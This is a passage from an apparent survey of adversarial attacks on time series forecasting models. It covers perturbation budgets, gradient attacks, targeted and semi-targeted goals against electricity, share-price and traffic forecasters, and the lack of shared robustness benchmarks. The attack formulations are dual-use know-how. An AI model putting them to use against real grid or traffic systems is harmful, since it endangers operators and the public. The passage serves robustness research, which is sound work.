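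The number of studies on attacking forecasting models depends partly on how forecasting is defined. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks* mentions poisoning attacks on autoregressive models, which predict each value from the values before it, so an error carries over into later steps. Models that predict road traffic, the paths of nearby vehicles, or the weather are also forecasting models, and a complete count would include attacks on all of them.

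The same applies to classification, though. Attacks on heartbeat classifiers, gesture recognition and fall detection often appear in medical or sensor research, and the 42 papers in the survey's largest group already include many on activity recognition. Adding neighbouring fields therefore increases both totals. The grid literature shows that attacks on forecasters started earlier than researchers writing about them tend to say. It doesn't show that they are as numerous as attacks on classifiers, and no source gives a count that could settle this.

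New attacks on forecasters have appeared steadily since then. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (2025), for instance, trains a model to imitate the perturbations of an earlier black-box attack, so the attacker needs far fewer queries. Research on classifiers has also continued, including work on trained generators by Baronov and colleagues in August 2026. The number of papers on attacking forecasters has clearly grown since 2020, but the ratio of those papers to papers on attacking classifiers may not have changed much.

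### No shared robustness test

A shared test makes a research problem more attractive because people can compare a new method with earlier ones without rebuilding everyone's experiments. Image classification has had such a test since *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by how well they withstand attack, based on more than 120 evaluations. Its ranking for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, lets attacks change pixel values by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model is tested with the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack. The leaderboard also includes results from attacks that other researchers have adapted to a particular defence.

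Forecasting has leaderboards as well, but they rank models by their error on unaltered data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, trace this practice back more than two decades and argue that it can lead people to choose fragile models. They tested 21 forecasters on six datasets after damaging the input windows in four ways, at five levels of difficulty. In one of the four, a faulty sensor corrupts the measurements that depend on it. The researchers left the future values unchanged, so the score measured how well a model predicted the true future from a damaged past. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data was the worst under these faults.

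*TS-Fault* is the closest counterpart to *RobustBench*, but it doesn't test adversarial robustness. Zhao and colleagues place each fault where it matters for the forecast, as an attacker might. They find these places partly by hiding stretches of the input and measuring how much a reference model's forecast changes. But they base the shape of the fault on a description of how equipment fails, not on the gradient of the model under test. They regard perturbations within a budget ε as mathematical objects that don't correspond to real faults.

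*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves out adversarial attacks. It tests forecasters against eight kinds of sensor fault, including drift, noise, missing data and a sensor stuck at its last reading. Every forecaster faces the same eight kinds of fault, whereas adversarial attacks depend on the model under attack. The paper does, however, include adversarial training among the remedies it tests.

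Zhang and colleagues come closer to a shared benchmark for adversarial attacks. They specify the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge, and apply the same procedure to six foundation models on eight datasets. However, this is a single study, without a leaderboard to which others can submit models.

Without a common procedure, results are hard to compare even when researchers use the same data. Mode and Hoque, Govindarajulu and colleagues, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues all attacked forecasts made from one public record of a French household's electricity use. Mode and Hoque converted the readings to hourly values and trained on the first three years. Govindarajulu and colleagues also used hourly values, but trained on 40% of the record with windows of only five readings. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues kept the readings at one-minute intervals, trained on a limited recent stretch, and measured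 the error only at the moments they had attacked. Mode and Hoque used a perturbation budget of ε = 0.2, while Govindarajulu and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1.5. A larger increase in error in one of these papers therefore doesn't mean that its attack is stronger or its model weaker.

The lack of a leaderboard probably helps explain why forecasting has been studied less than image classification. It doesn't explain well why forecasting might also trail time series classification, which seems to have no leaderboard either. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks* lists the lack of standard evaluation protocols among the weaknesses of the whole field and proposes a time series version of AutoAttack to fill the gap. Researchers studying time series classifiers did have common data in the UCR archive, but they still had to choose their own attacks and budgets.

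### Deep networks came late to forecasting

Gradient attacks need a model with a useful gradient, and they attract more interest when people rely on that model. Image classification already met both conditions when Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet in 2013, because neural networks were the leading image classifiers. Forecasters at that time had little reason to use neural networks.

The best record of this is the M competitions, a series of forecasting competitions run by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. In each, entrants forecast a large set of series and the organisers compared the forecasts with the values that followed. *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedic review of the field, reports that simple methods were at least as accurate as more complex ones, including neural networks, in the first competition in 1982 and the third in 2000. One simple method was exponential smoothing,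 which forecasts from an average that gives recent values more weight. Statistical methods again did better in NN3, a separate competition for neural networks, although the networks were catching up.

The fourth competition, M4, ended in May 2018, and one of its aims was to bring machine learning methods into the comparison. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the benchmark, a combination of simple statistical forecasts. Only one beat a method that does little more than repeat the last value after adjusting for the season. The winner was a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, with an average error almost 10% below the benchmark's. Ten months later, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked ResNet, a leading time series classifier. A paper that attacked a pure neural forecaster in 2018 would have targeted a method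 less accurate than a combination of simple forecasts, at least on the kind of series in M4.

The fifth competition, M5, concerned retail sales and ended in June 2020. This time all of the 50 best methods used machine learning, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024). *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that methods based on decision trees dominated the top ranks, especially gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Deep networks had a smaller role, though some teams included ones such as DeepAR and N-BEATS in their combinations.

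This matters for attacks because a decision tree compares input values with thresholds. Its output changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, and the fast gradient sign method would leave the input unchanged. (The "gradient" in "gradient boosting" refers to how the trees are trained.) An attacker could still use queries or a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues had done with image classifiers. But applying the standard image attacks with little effort would have meant passing over most of the winning methods in M5 and picking a neural network. Mode and Hoque chose neural networks three months later, and remarked that only a few forecasting methods used deep learning compared with the number that didn't.

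Outside the competitions, Mode and Hoque could also point to deep networks that forecast traffic flow, air pollution, solar radiation and the load on power grids. The 2019 attacks on load forecasts came before M5 had finished. Late adoption can explain why there was little work before about 2019 and why the early attacks were concentrated in a few applied fields. It does less to explain why Su and colleagues still found the literature limited in 2026. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) dates the main period of deep forecasting models to 2012–2024 and the period of pretrained foundation models to 2024–2026, so attackers have had suitable targets for years.

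Doubts about those targets persisted. Zeng and colleagues showed that DLinear, which splits a series into trend and seasonal parts and then applies a single linear layer, matched or beat forecasters based on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) recounts the argument that followed. Other researchers answered with better transformers, and some practitioners pointed out that transformers help when a forecast depends on how several variables interact. Then a model called FITS matched PatchTST, a strong transformer, with about 10,000 to 50,000 parameters, less than a hundredth of what the transformers used. The paper describes the debate as ongoing, with each side proposing a model and reporting its scores.

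A linear forecaster is easy to attack, and there is less to discover about how to do it, because a single gradient step finds the largest change to any one predicted value, as it does for the score of a linear classifier. If such a model forecasts about as well as a transformer, an elaborate attack on the transformer matters less to a practitioner, who could switch to the simpler model. This may have reduced interest in attacks on deep forecasters, though none of the papers on attacks gives it as a reason.

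Foundation models are strong forecasters, but they don't always beat simpler methods. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) treats models such as Chronos and TimesFM as strong general-purpose baselines, along with classical statistical methods, which cost less to run. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, foundation models had the lowest error of all on clean data. In tests by Windmann and colleagues, Chronos-2 did no better than repeating the last value on two of the four datasets, one of air quality and one of wind power.

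Public benchmarks can't easily show whether foundation models forecast better than classical methods, because a foundation model may have seen the test data during training. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, only about 6% of which had never appeared in any model's training data. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and compared 12-step forecasts from TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, with those from classical methods. Neither was better overall. For every combination of process and series length, the error of TimesFM-3 was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while each classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one combination. Those large errors came mostly from series with only two seasonal cycles, too few to fit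 a seasonal pattern. An automatic version of ARIMA, a classical method that predicts from past values and past errors, was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series from a seasonal ARIMA process with four or more cycles.

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested TimesFM-3 on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. It was about as accurate as the entries that placed fifth to seventh in 2018, and less accurate than the top four. In late 2026, a researcher who wanted to attack the most accurate forecaster for those series would still have to choose a method from that competition.

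## Replacing the class label with a number

To attack a forecaster instead of a classifier, an attacker only has to replace cross-entropy with squared error. Su and colleagues describe the first attacks on forecasters, including Heinrich and colleagues' attack on wind power forecasting, this way.

### Image attacks on two forecasting tasks

Mode and Hoque made this change in 2020 and attacked a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which use gates to control how much of the past they carry forward. The networks forecast a French household's electricity use from 14 hours of seven measurements, such as voltage and current. They also forecast Google's opening share price from the previous 60 days of prices and trading volumes.

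Mode and Hoque measured the damage by root mean squared error (RMSE). With ε = 0.2, the fast gradient sign method raised RMSE by 11% to 19.9% on the household data and by 12.9% to 16% on the share prices. The basic iterative method, which took 200 steps of 0.001, raised RMSE more for every network. Errors at some hours were much larger than the average. At one hour, the iterative attack lowered the convolutional network's forecast from 2.10 to 0.37 kilowatts, and at another it raised the forecast from 4.51 to 6.94.

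They then tested each network on adversarial examples made against the other two. The table gives the rise in RMSE under the iterative method.

| Examples made against | Household: convolutional | Household: LSTM | Household: GRU | Shares: convolutional | Shares: LSTM | Shares: GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 25.9% | 18.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| LSTM | 16.9% | 22.9% | 11.2% | 18.6% | 27.2% | 16.4% |
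| GRU | 16.5% | 11.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 28.9% |

Every attack transferred, and the examples made against the convolutional network transferred best. On the share prices, the fast method's examples raised the LSTM's error by 16.9% when made against the convolutional network, but by only 12.9% when made against the LSTM itself. Full access to a model should not make an attack weaker, so the method's single step evidently missed the worst perturbation for the LSTM.

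Mode and Hoque did not compare their attacks with random noise of the same size, a comparison Szegedy and colleagues had made with handwritten digits. Some of the rise in forecasting error could therefore come simply from changing readings by up to 0.2.

### An attempt to compare the two tasks

Galib and Bashyal attacked both classifiers and forecasters in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*. They trained seven recurrent, convolutional and mixed networks on five forecasting datasets and one classification dataset. The forecasters took 23 values of temperature, humidity, wind speed, electricity use or hurricane intensity and predicted the next one. The classifiers used a 117-second recording of brain activity to tell whether a person's eyes were open or closed.

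The fast gradient sign method cut the LSTM's accuracy on the eye recordings from 82% to 59%. On the forecasting datasets, it raised the LSTM's RMSE almost ninefold for electricity use, from 0.03 to 0.26, and by less than half for hurricane intensity, from 0.21 to 0.30. Neither increase can be compared directly with the 23-point drop in accuracy, because RMSE and accuracy are measured on different scales.

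Relative increases in error are also hard to compare between forecasters. On the temperature data, the fast method raised the LSTM's RMSE from 0.03 to 0.09 and the GRU's from 0.01 to 0.09. That is a threefold rise for the LSTM and a ninefold rise for the GRU, but the GRU looks more fragile only because it was more accurate before the attack.

The perturbation budgets differed as well. Galib and Bashyal used values of ε between 0.1 and 0.3 and tuned the settings separately for each attack and model. This may be why the fast method seemed stronger than the iterative one, which raised the LSTM's RMSE on electricity use to only 0.09. They suggest that the iterative method was weak because it starts from the original input, but the fast method starts there too.

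Adversarial training reduced the LSTM's error on electricity use under the fast method from 0.26 to 0.06. However, Galib and Bashyal appear to have tested the retrained networks on perturbations computed for the original ones. An attacker with access to the retrained network would compute new perturbations, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

A fairer comparison would use the same series, network design and attack budget for both tasks. It would still need a rule for when a forecast has failed, comparable to a change in the classifier's predicted class.

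### A linear forecaster under attack

A linear forecaster multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results: ŷ = w·x. A perturbation δ therefore changes the forecast by w·δ. Since no entry of δ can exceed ε in size,

|w·δ| ≤ ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_L|)

The attacker reaches this bound by adding ε to every reading with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every reading with a negative weight, as with a linear classifier. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) uses a more general form of the bound to derive attacks on both classifiers and regression models.

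The simplest forecaster repeats the last reading. Its only nonzero weight is 1, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker can move the forecast by 0.1. Another simple forecaster takes the difference between the last two readings and extends it 10 steps ahead:

ŷ = x(t) + 10 · (x(t) − x(t−1)) = 11x(t) − 10x(t−1)

The absolute weights now add up to 21, so the attacker can move the forecast by 2.1. Suppose demand was 4.8 gigawatts an hour ago and is 5.0 now. The forecast for ten hours ahead is 7.0, but it becomes 9.1 if the attacker changes the readings to 4.7 and 5.1. For a trend carried h steps ahead, the largest shift is (2h + 1)ε, so the same two changes move the forecast further as the horizon grows.

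Averaging protects a forecaster from random errors but not from an attacker. A forecast equal to the mean of 24 readings gives each reading a weight of 1/24, and the weights add up to 1. Independent random errors of ±0.1 mostly cancel and typically move this forecast by about 0.02, but an attacker who raises all 24 readings by 0.1 moves it by the full 0.1.

No useful linear forecaster can do much better than that. If demand has been constant, a sensible forecaster predicts the same constant, which requires the weights to add up to 1. Their absolute values then add up to at least 1, so the attacker can always move the forecast by at least ε. A model that ignores its input is unaffected by the attack, but *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) points out that a constant function is not useful.

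The same arithmetic has different consequences for a classifier, because the class changes only if the score crosses the boundary. In the example with three readings, ε = 0.1 was enough to change the class of a winter day with a score of 0.2, but it would not have changed the class of a day with a score of 1. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.2/4 = 0.05 for the first day and 1/4 = 0.25 for the second.

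The linear forecaster has no such smallest budget. A given ε allows the same maximum shift in the forecast for every window, and that maximum shrinks in proportion to ε. Balda and colleagues say that regression has no "natural margin". A large change in a classifier's scores may be useless to an attacker if it leads away from the decision boundary, but an attacker on a regression model only has to move the output as far as possible.

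The definition of an adversarial example borrowed from classification doesn't work for forecasting. Mode and Hoque call an altered series adversarial if it stays within the perturbation budget and its forecast differs from the original. They also describe the attack as a search for the smallest change that makes the two forecasts differ. For a classifier, this search leads to the decision boundary. But a forecast usually changes a little whenever the input does, so almost every perturbation within the budget qualifies, and there is always a smaller one that also changes the forecast.

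*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) avoids this problem by defining the adversarial example as the permitted input that causes the largest deviation in the output. This gives the attacker a clear target. But under this definition every window has an adversarial example, even if the largest deviation is too small to matter.

### Two standards of correctness

A slightly altered photograph keeps its correct label, but a forecast can be judged against two standards. The first is what actually happens. Falsifying the record of last night's electricity demand does not change how much people will use tomorrow, unless someone acts on the forecast in a way that affects demand. The second is the best forecast for the data as shown, which should change with the data, because a steeper rise in the record justifies a higher forecast.

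Nguyen and Raff, who attacked models of house prices and other quantities, say the main difference between classification and regression is that a classifier should ideally not respond at all to a small perturbation, while a regression model has to respond somewhat to any change in its input. Their experiments still treat the original answer as correct after the attack. They admit in a footnote that this is "not absolutely true" and say they assume it for simplicity.

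Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack on a classifier. Depending on the definition, an attack succeeds when the model's output on the altered input differs from its output on the original, from the correct answer for the original, or from the correct answer for the altered input. They note that the definitions extend to other loss functions, so the same comparisons are possible for forecasts.

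To apply them to the trend forecast, suppose that demand turns out to be 6.4 gigawatts and that trends in this series continue at only half their strength. The best forecast then adds five times the last hourly change instead of ten, which gives 6.0 gigawatts for the original record and 7.1 for the altered one.

| What to compare with the attacked forecast of 9.1 | Value | Difference |
|---|---|---|
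| The model's forecast from the original record | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| The demand that occurs | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| The best forecast for the altered record | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Diochnos and colleagues observe that the definitions agree if the model was right about the original input and the correct answer is the same for nearby inputs. Both conditions are reasonable for an accurate classifier and clear photographs, but neither fits forecasting well, because a numerical forecast almost never equals the outcome exactly and the best forecast changes with the input record.

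The error can be split into parts with different causes. If m(x) is the best possible forecast for a record x, then

f(x′) − y = [f(x′) − m(x′)] + [m(x′) − m(x)] + [m(x) − y]

In the example, this is 2.7 = 2.0 + 1.1 − 0.4. The model's exaggeration of trends accounts for the 2.0, half of which was already there before the attack. The 1.1 comes from the false data, and even the best forecaster would make this error if it treated the record as accurate. The −0.4 is the part of demand that nobody could have predicted.

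A grid operator has to deal with the whole error of 2.7, whatever its cause. A developer trying to improve the model needs to know about the 2.0, because reducing the 1.1 would also make the model respond less to genuine changes in demand. Experiments on real data generally report only the total, since nobody knows the best possible forecast for a real series. A large error under attack may therefore mean that the model is badly built or that recent readings matter a great deal in that series.

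Nguyen and Raff suggest estimating how much the output should change by finding the most similar example in the training data and taking the difference between the two known answers as the permitted change. If the most similar day led to demand 0.8 gigawatts higher, they would treat a shift of up to 0.8 gigawatts as reasonable and penalise only a larger one. They warn that such local estimates are particularly difficult for unusual cases, which have few close neighbours.

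### Acceptable and unacceptable errors

A model that outputs a number has no class boundary to cross, so an attack on it needs a chosen threshold for success. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), which attacks networks that predict a number from an image, counts an attack as successful if the output moves by at least a chosen amount θ. The loss it minimises is θ minus the size of the movement. Since θ is a constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, so the attacker looks for the same perturbation whatever the threshold and uses θ only to decide whether the result counts as a success.

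Su and colleagues give a fuller definition for forecasting, with two thresholds on the error. A perturbation δ within the budget is adversarial if

ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ ξ and ℓ(f(x + δ), y) > γ, where ξ ≤ γ

Here ℓ is a measure of forecasting error, ξ is the largest acceptable error, and γ is the level above which an error counts as a failure. An error between ξ and γ is neither acceptable nor a failure. The condition with ξ requires the model to forecast well before the attack. Karim and colleagues applied a similar rule to classifiers, counting only series that the model had originally classified correctly.

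In the demand example, the error rises from 0.6 to 2.7 gigawatts, so the perturbation is adversarial with ξ = 1 and γ = 2. The same perturbation and forecasts would not qualify with γ = 3, because the attacked forecast's error is too small, or with ξ = 0.5, because the original forecast's error is too large.

Requiring a good clean forecast, as the test with ξ does, would exclude many of the moments that some attackers prefer. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attack an electricity forecaster at fewer than 10% of time steps, when its prediction interval (the range predicted to contain the next value) is wide compared with recent ones. They describe a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally means that the forecast is uncertain, so their attack probably selects moments when the clean forecast is already poor.

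Su and colleagues give no values for ξ or γ. They write that training the model meets the condition on the clean error in practice, and that maximising the loss meets the condition on the attacked error. But maximising the loss gives the largest error the attacker can find, which may still be below γ. In their experiments they report average errors and percentage increases instead of counting the windows that satisfy the definition.

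Their results show how hard it would be to choose one value of γ for everyone. They tested four forecasters and let the attacker change each reading by up to 10%. On data from electricity transformers, their strongest attack raised SegRNN's mean squared error from 0.377 to 0.416, but TimesNet's error was 0.446 without any attack. A threshold on average error low enough to count SegRNN's forecasts under attack as failures would therefore also reject TimesNet's ordinary forecasts. On road traffic data, iTransformer's error under the strongest attack was 0.459, which was lower than the other three models' errors without an attack, all at least 0.564.

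A threshold makes more sense when it is based on how the forecast will be used. In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) studied models that predict traffic speeds at many roadside sensors. They altered the readings of a single sensor and counted another sensor as affected if the error in its predicted speed was more than 5 km/h. They don't explain why they chose 5 km/h, but a traffic engineer could at least judge whether an error of that size matters.

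The harm an error causes may also depend on its direction. Mode and Hoque note that underestimating electricity demand can leave the grid short of power, while overestimating it wastes fuel and money. An operator might reasonably tolerate a larger error in one direction than in the other. Squared error is the same in both directions for errors of equal size, so an attack that maximises it may not be the most harmful one for the operator.

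Researchers studying classifiers also make choices, such as the size of ε, but once they have fixed the model, data and attack, anyone can count the changed classes. For a forecaster, the count also depends on the threshold γ, and a bank, a grid operator and a shop may need different values. This makes it hard to define a shared success rate, but it does not make the models harder to attack, because the gradient does not depend on γ.

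### The unknown future at the time of the attack

The attack formula contains the correct answer y, which for a forecast is a value that does not yet exist. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun call this the "temporal gap". An attacker who alters traffic readings at 11:30 to spoil the forecast for 11:35 cannot know the traffic at 11:35. A researcher experimenting on historical data knows it and can put it into the loss, but this gives the simulated attacker information that a real one would lack.

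The gradient of the squared error for a single predicted value shows what this information is worth:

∇ₓ(ŷ − y)² = 2(ŷ − y) · ∇ₓŷ

The true value y appears in the gradient only in the factor ŷ − y. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the attacker uses y only to determine whether the clean forecast is too high or too low. The attacker then pushes the forecast further in that direction. When the model forecasts several time steps, the clean errors also determine how much weight the attack gives each predicted value.

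If a linear forecaster has clean error e and an attacker can shift its forecast by at most s, an attacker who knows which direction increases the error can raise the squared error from e² to (|e| + s)². An attacker who guesses at random gets (|e| + s)² half the time and (|e| − s)² the other half, for an average of e² + s². In the demand example, e is 0.6, and a small budget of ε = 0.01 gives s = 0.21. Knowing the direction raises the squared error from 0.36 to about 0.66, while guessing raises it to about 0.40 on average. A wrong guess improves the forecast, reducing the squared error to about 0.15.

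This matters most for weak attacks. An attacker who knows the future can raise such a forecaster's squared error by 10% by shifting the forecast by only about 5% of the clean error. The same shift by an attacker who guessed would raise the squared error by about 0.25%. Su and colleagues use the true future in their loss, and their strongest attack raised the error an average of 10.9% on the transformer data and 9.5% on the traffic data. The calculation does not apply exactly to their models, which predict 96 values at once, but it suggests that much of the damage may depend on knowing the future.

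Attacks also improved some forecasts in Su and colleagues' experiments. On the traffic data, five of the eight rival attacks lowered the mean squared error of SegRNN, one of them by 3.8%. Su and colleagues required each reading to have the same altered value in every window, so when a rival attack produced conflicting perturbations for a reading, they picked one at random. The resulting mixture probably no longer pushed any single forecast toward a larger error.

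Needing to know the future also complicates the usual labels for attacks. Mode and Hoque describe their transferred examples as black-box attacks because the attacker has no access to the target network. But their formula for the perturbation uses the true future value, so an attacker who followed it would have to know the next hour's electricity use.

Using the true answer to compute an attack can cause problems even when that answer is available. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an effect called label leaking in image classifiers. After training on examples from the fast gradient sign method, a classifier was more accurate on such examples than on clean images. The method had used the true label to compute the perturbation, and the classifier had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true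 label, and the paper recommends those attacks for testing robustness.

The same could happen to a forecaster, because the direction of the perturbation shows whether the clean forecast was too high or too low. A model that learned to recognise this pattern could correct its forecast without becoming more robust. None of the experiments on forecasters described here tests for this.

An attacker who lacks the true answer can substitute the model's own prediction on the clean input, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did against classifiers. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* does the same for forecasters, to prevent information leakage. The attacker then tries to move the forecast as far as possible from the original forecast rather than from the true value.

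With squared error, however, replacing y with the clean forecast disables a gradient attack that starts from the original input. The factor ŷ − y is then zero, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method changes nothing. A classifier does not have this problem because it almost never gives its predicted class a probability of exactly 1. In the three-reading example, the probability of winter was 0.55, which left a factor of 0.45 in the gradient.

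There are several ways round this. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point, where the forecast already differs a little from the clean one. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities* instead moves the forecast towards a sequence of random noise with the same mean and spread as the input. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun considered using the latest reading in place of the future but judged that the resulting perturbations might be too weak, so they push the forecast towards the highest speed in the dataset when traffic is slow and towards the lowest when it is fast.

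Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, add a little random noise to the model's own forecast and use the result in place of the true future values. They say the noise makes the attack directions more varied. It also gives the attacker an error to increase, and therefore a gradient to follow. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker has the model and the input but not the future values. They still recommend attacks that use the true values for studying a model's weaknesses and for adversarial training, where the developer already has the historical record.

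The experiments allow a rough comparison between attackers who know the true future and those who don't. The target was a model that forecasts traffic speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the attacker could alter 10% of the sensors. Without the true future, the attack raised the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) from 1.98 to 6.13, a factor of about 3.1. With the true future, it raised the error of a retrained version of the model from 2.03 to 6.47, a factor of about 3.2. An attacker who had neither the true future nor the model, and used a substitute network instead, still raised the error from 1.98 to 4.56.

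Knowing the model evidently helped the attacker more here than knowing the future. But the budget was 0.5 on a scale where speeds ran from 0 to 1, so the attack could shift forecasts by much more than their clean error. The linear calculation implies that knowing the true future should help little with a budget this large and much more with a tight one. The attacker who knew the true future also had the latest traffic readings, which the grey-box attacker had to estimate, so even the small difference between their results may not come entirely from knowing the future.

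## What the attacker aims for and how success is measured

Researchers measure attacks on classifiers by their success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the attack succeeds. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives the usual formulas. An untargeted attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds when f(x′) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants.

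Neither count works for forecasts, because a forecast almost never exactly equals the true value or the attacker's target. An attacker who wants a forecast of 35 gigawatts would presumably accept 34.9 but might not accept 33. The goal is therefore to increase the forecast's distance from the true value or reduce its distance from the target.

### Three kinds of goal

Heinrich and colleagues sort attacks on regression models by how much the attacker specifies about the output. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the largest possible error:

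maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over permitted δ

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a whole forecast t, with one value for each step of the horizon, and tries to bring the model's output as close to it as possible:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over permitted δ

Semi-targeted attacks lie between the two. The attacker wants a large error but keeps the forecast within a lower bound a and an upper bound b:

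maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over permitted δ, subject to a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b

The bounds address a practical weakness of untargeted attacks. An attacker who maximises the error does not control the resulting forecast, which may be so implausible that an operator rejects it. By contrast, a forecast that a wind farm will run at 60% of capacity may be badly wrong and still look ordinary.

Projected gradient descent works for all three goals. For a targeted attack, each step reduces the forecast's distance to t instead of increasing its distance to y. For a semi-targeted attack, Heinrich and colleagues subtract a penalty from the loss, equal to 1,000 times the forecast's deviation from the permitted band. While the forecast is outside the band, the penalty dominates the gradient and moves the forecast into it. Once the forecast is inside, the penalty is zero and the attack goes back to increasing the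 error.

They also count directional attacks as semi-targeted. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* had already used such an attack in 2019. It minimises γ · f(x + δ), with γ = 1 to lower the forecast and γ = −1 to raise it.

This objective does not contain the true future, so the attacker does not need to know it. A targeted attack with a fixed target does not require the true future either. It can also start from the original input without random noise, because the forecast for that input differs from the target.

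### Targets that no input can produce

The two groups that presented targeted attacks on forecasters as new in early 2023 were preceded by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), who worked out in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* how to pull a linear model's forecasts towards a chosen series. Despite the title, their attacker changes only the recent values that a fixed model reads, so this is an evasion attack in the terms used here. A third group, Chen, Dost and colleagues (2023), also wrote in *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting* that no systematic approach existed. Their black-box attack, nVita, changes only a few values. According to *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, nVita keeps a population of candidate perturbations, mutates and combines them, and in a targeted attack selects those with the smallest absolute distance to the target.

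Alfeld and colleagues showed that even an attacker with no budget limit cannot reach some targets. In their example, a model predicts each day's value as 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value from the day before that, and uses its own predictions to forecast further ahead. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts for Wednesday to Friday are 0.4, −1 and −0.74.

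Suppose the attacker can freely change the values for Monday and Tuesday and wants the forecast for Wednesday to Friday to be (1, 10, 10). The model can't produce this forecast, because after forecasting 1 and 10 it must forecast 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 for Friday. The attacker controls two numbers but wants to set three. The closest possible forecast in squared error is about (−1.1, 11.7, 6.5), and Alfeld and colleagues call its distance from the target the attacker's "disappointment". This problem is rare with classifiers, because a working classifier outputs each of its classes for some input.

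They also fitted a model to US natural gas prices from 2014 and simulated two attackers. One wanted spikes on the fifth and tenth days of a ten-day forecast, and the other wanted dips on the same days. Both aimed for prices 0.15 from the average on those days, but they could only raise past values, by no more than 0.1 in total. The first attacker came very close to the best forecast the model could produce. The second got the later dip but largely missed the earlier one, although a less constrained attacker could have produced both. A forecast that stays far from its target may therefore reflect the attacker's limits or the model's structure, and neither necessarily makes the model robust to other targets.

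### Direction, amplitude and time window

Govindarajulu and colleagues define their targets relative to the model's own forecast ŷ:

- A directional target is ŷ + α · |ŷ|, with α = 1 for up and α = −1 for down.
- An amplitude target is ŷ with every value above a threshold cut down to that threshold.
- A time-window target applies one of these changes only between two chosen times.

For a positive forecast, the upward target is twice the original value and the downward target is zero. An attacker with a small budget usually reaches neither, so these targets mainly set the direction of the attack. The amplitude target is more precise and could hide a peak. With a threshold of 30 gigawatts, a forecast of 31, 29 and 28 becomes 30, 29 and 28.

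One study tested three attacks on recurrent networks that forecast household electricity use and Google's share price: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and a version of projected gradient descent that adds momentum and halves its step when progress stalls. With ε = 0.1, all three shifted the forecasts up or down much as intended. But the fast gradient sign method failed on amplitude targets. It pushed the whole share price forecast down instead of cutting it off at the threshold.

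The linear trend forecaster used earlier, ŷ = 11x(t) − 10x(t−1), shows why a full-size step suits an attacker who wants the largest possible error, but not one who wants a particular forecast nearby. It forecasts 7.0 gigawatts, and a full step with ε = 0.1 moves this by 2.1. If the target is 6.5, the fast method overshoots to 4.9, ending further from the target than it started. An iterative attack with steps of 0.01 moves the forecast by 0.21 at a time, through 6.79 to 6.58 and 6.37, and then moves back and forth around the target.

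Govindarajulu and colleagues also argue that targeted attacks are harder to detect. They compared forecast errors before and after each attack using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The table lists this statistic for projected gradient descent with ε = 0.1.

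| Goal | Share price | Household electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.959 | 1.0 |
| Directional, up | 0.676 | 0.704 |
| Directional, down | 0.708 | 0.572 |
| Amplitude | 0.113 | 0.12 |
| Time window, up | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| Time window, down | 0.157 | 0.14 |
| Time window, amplitude | 0.044 | 0.036 |

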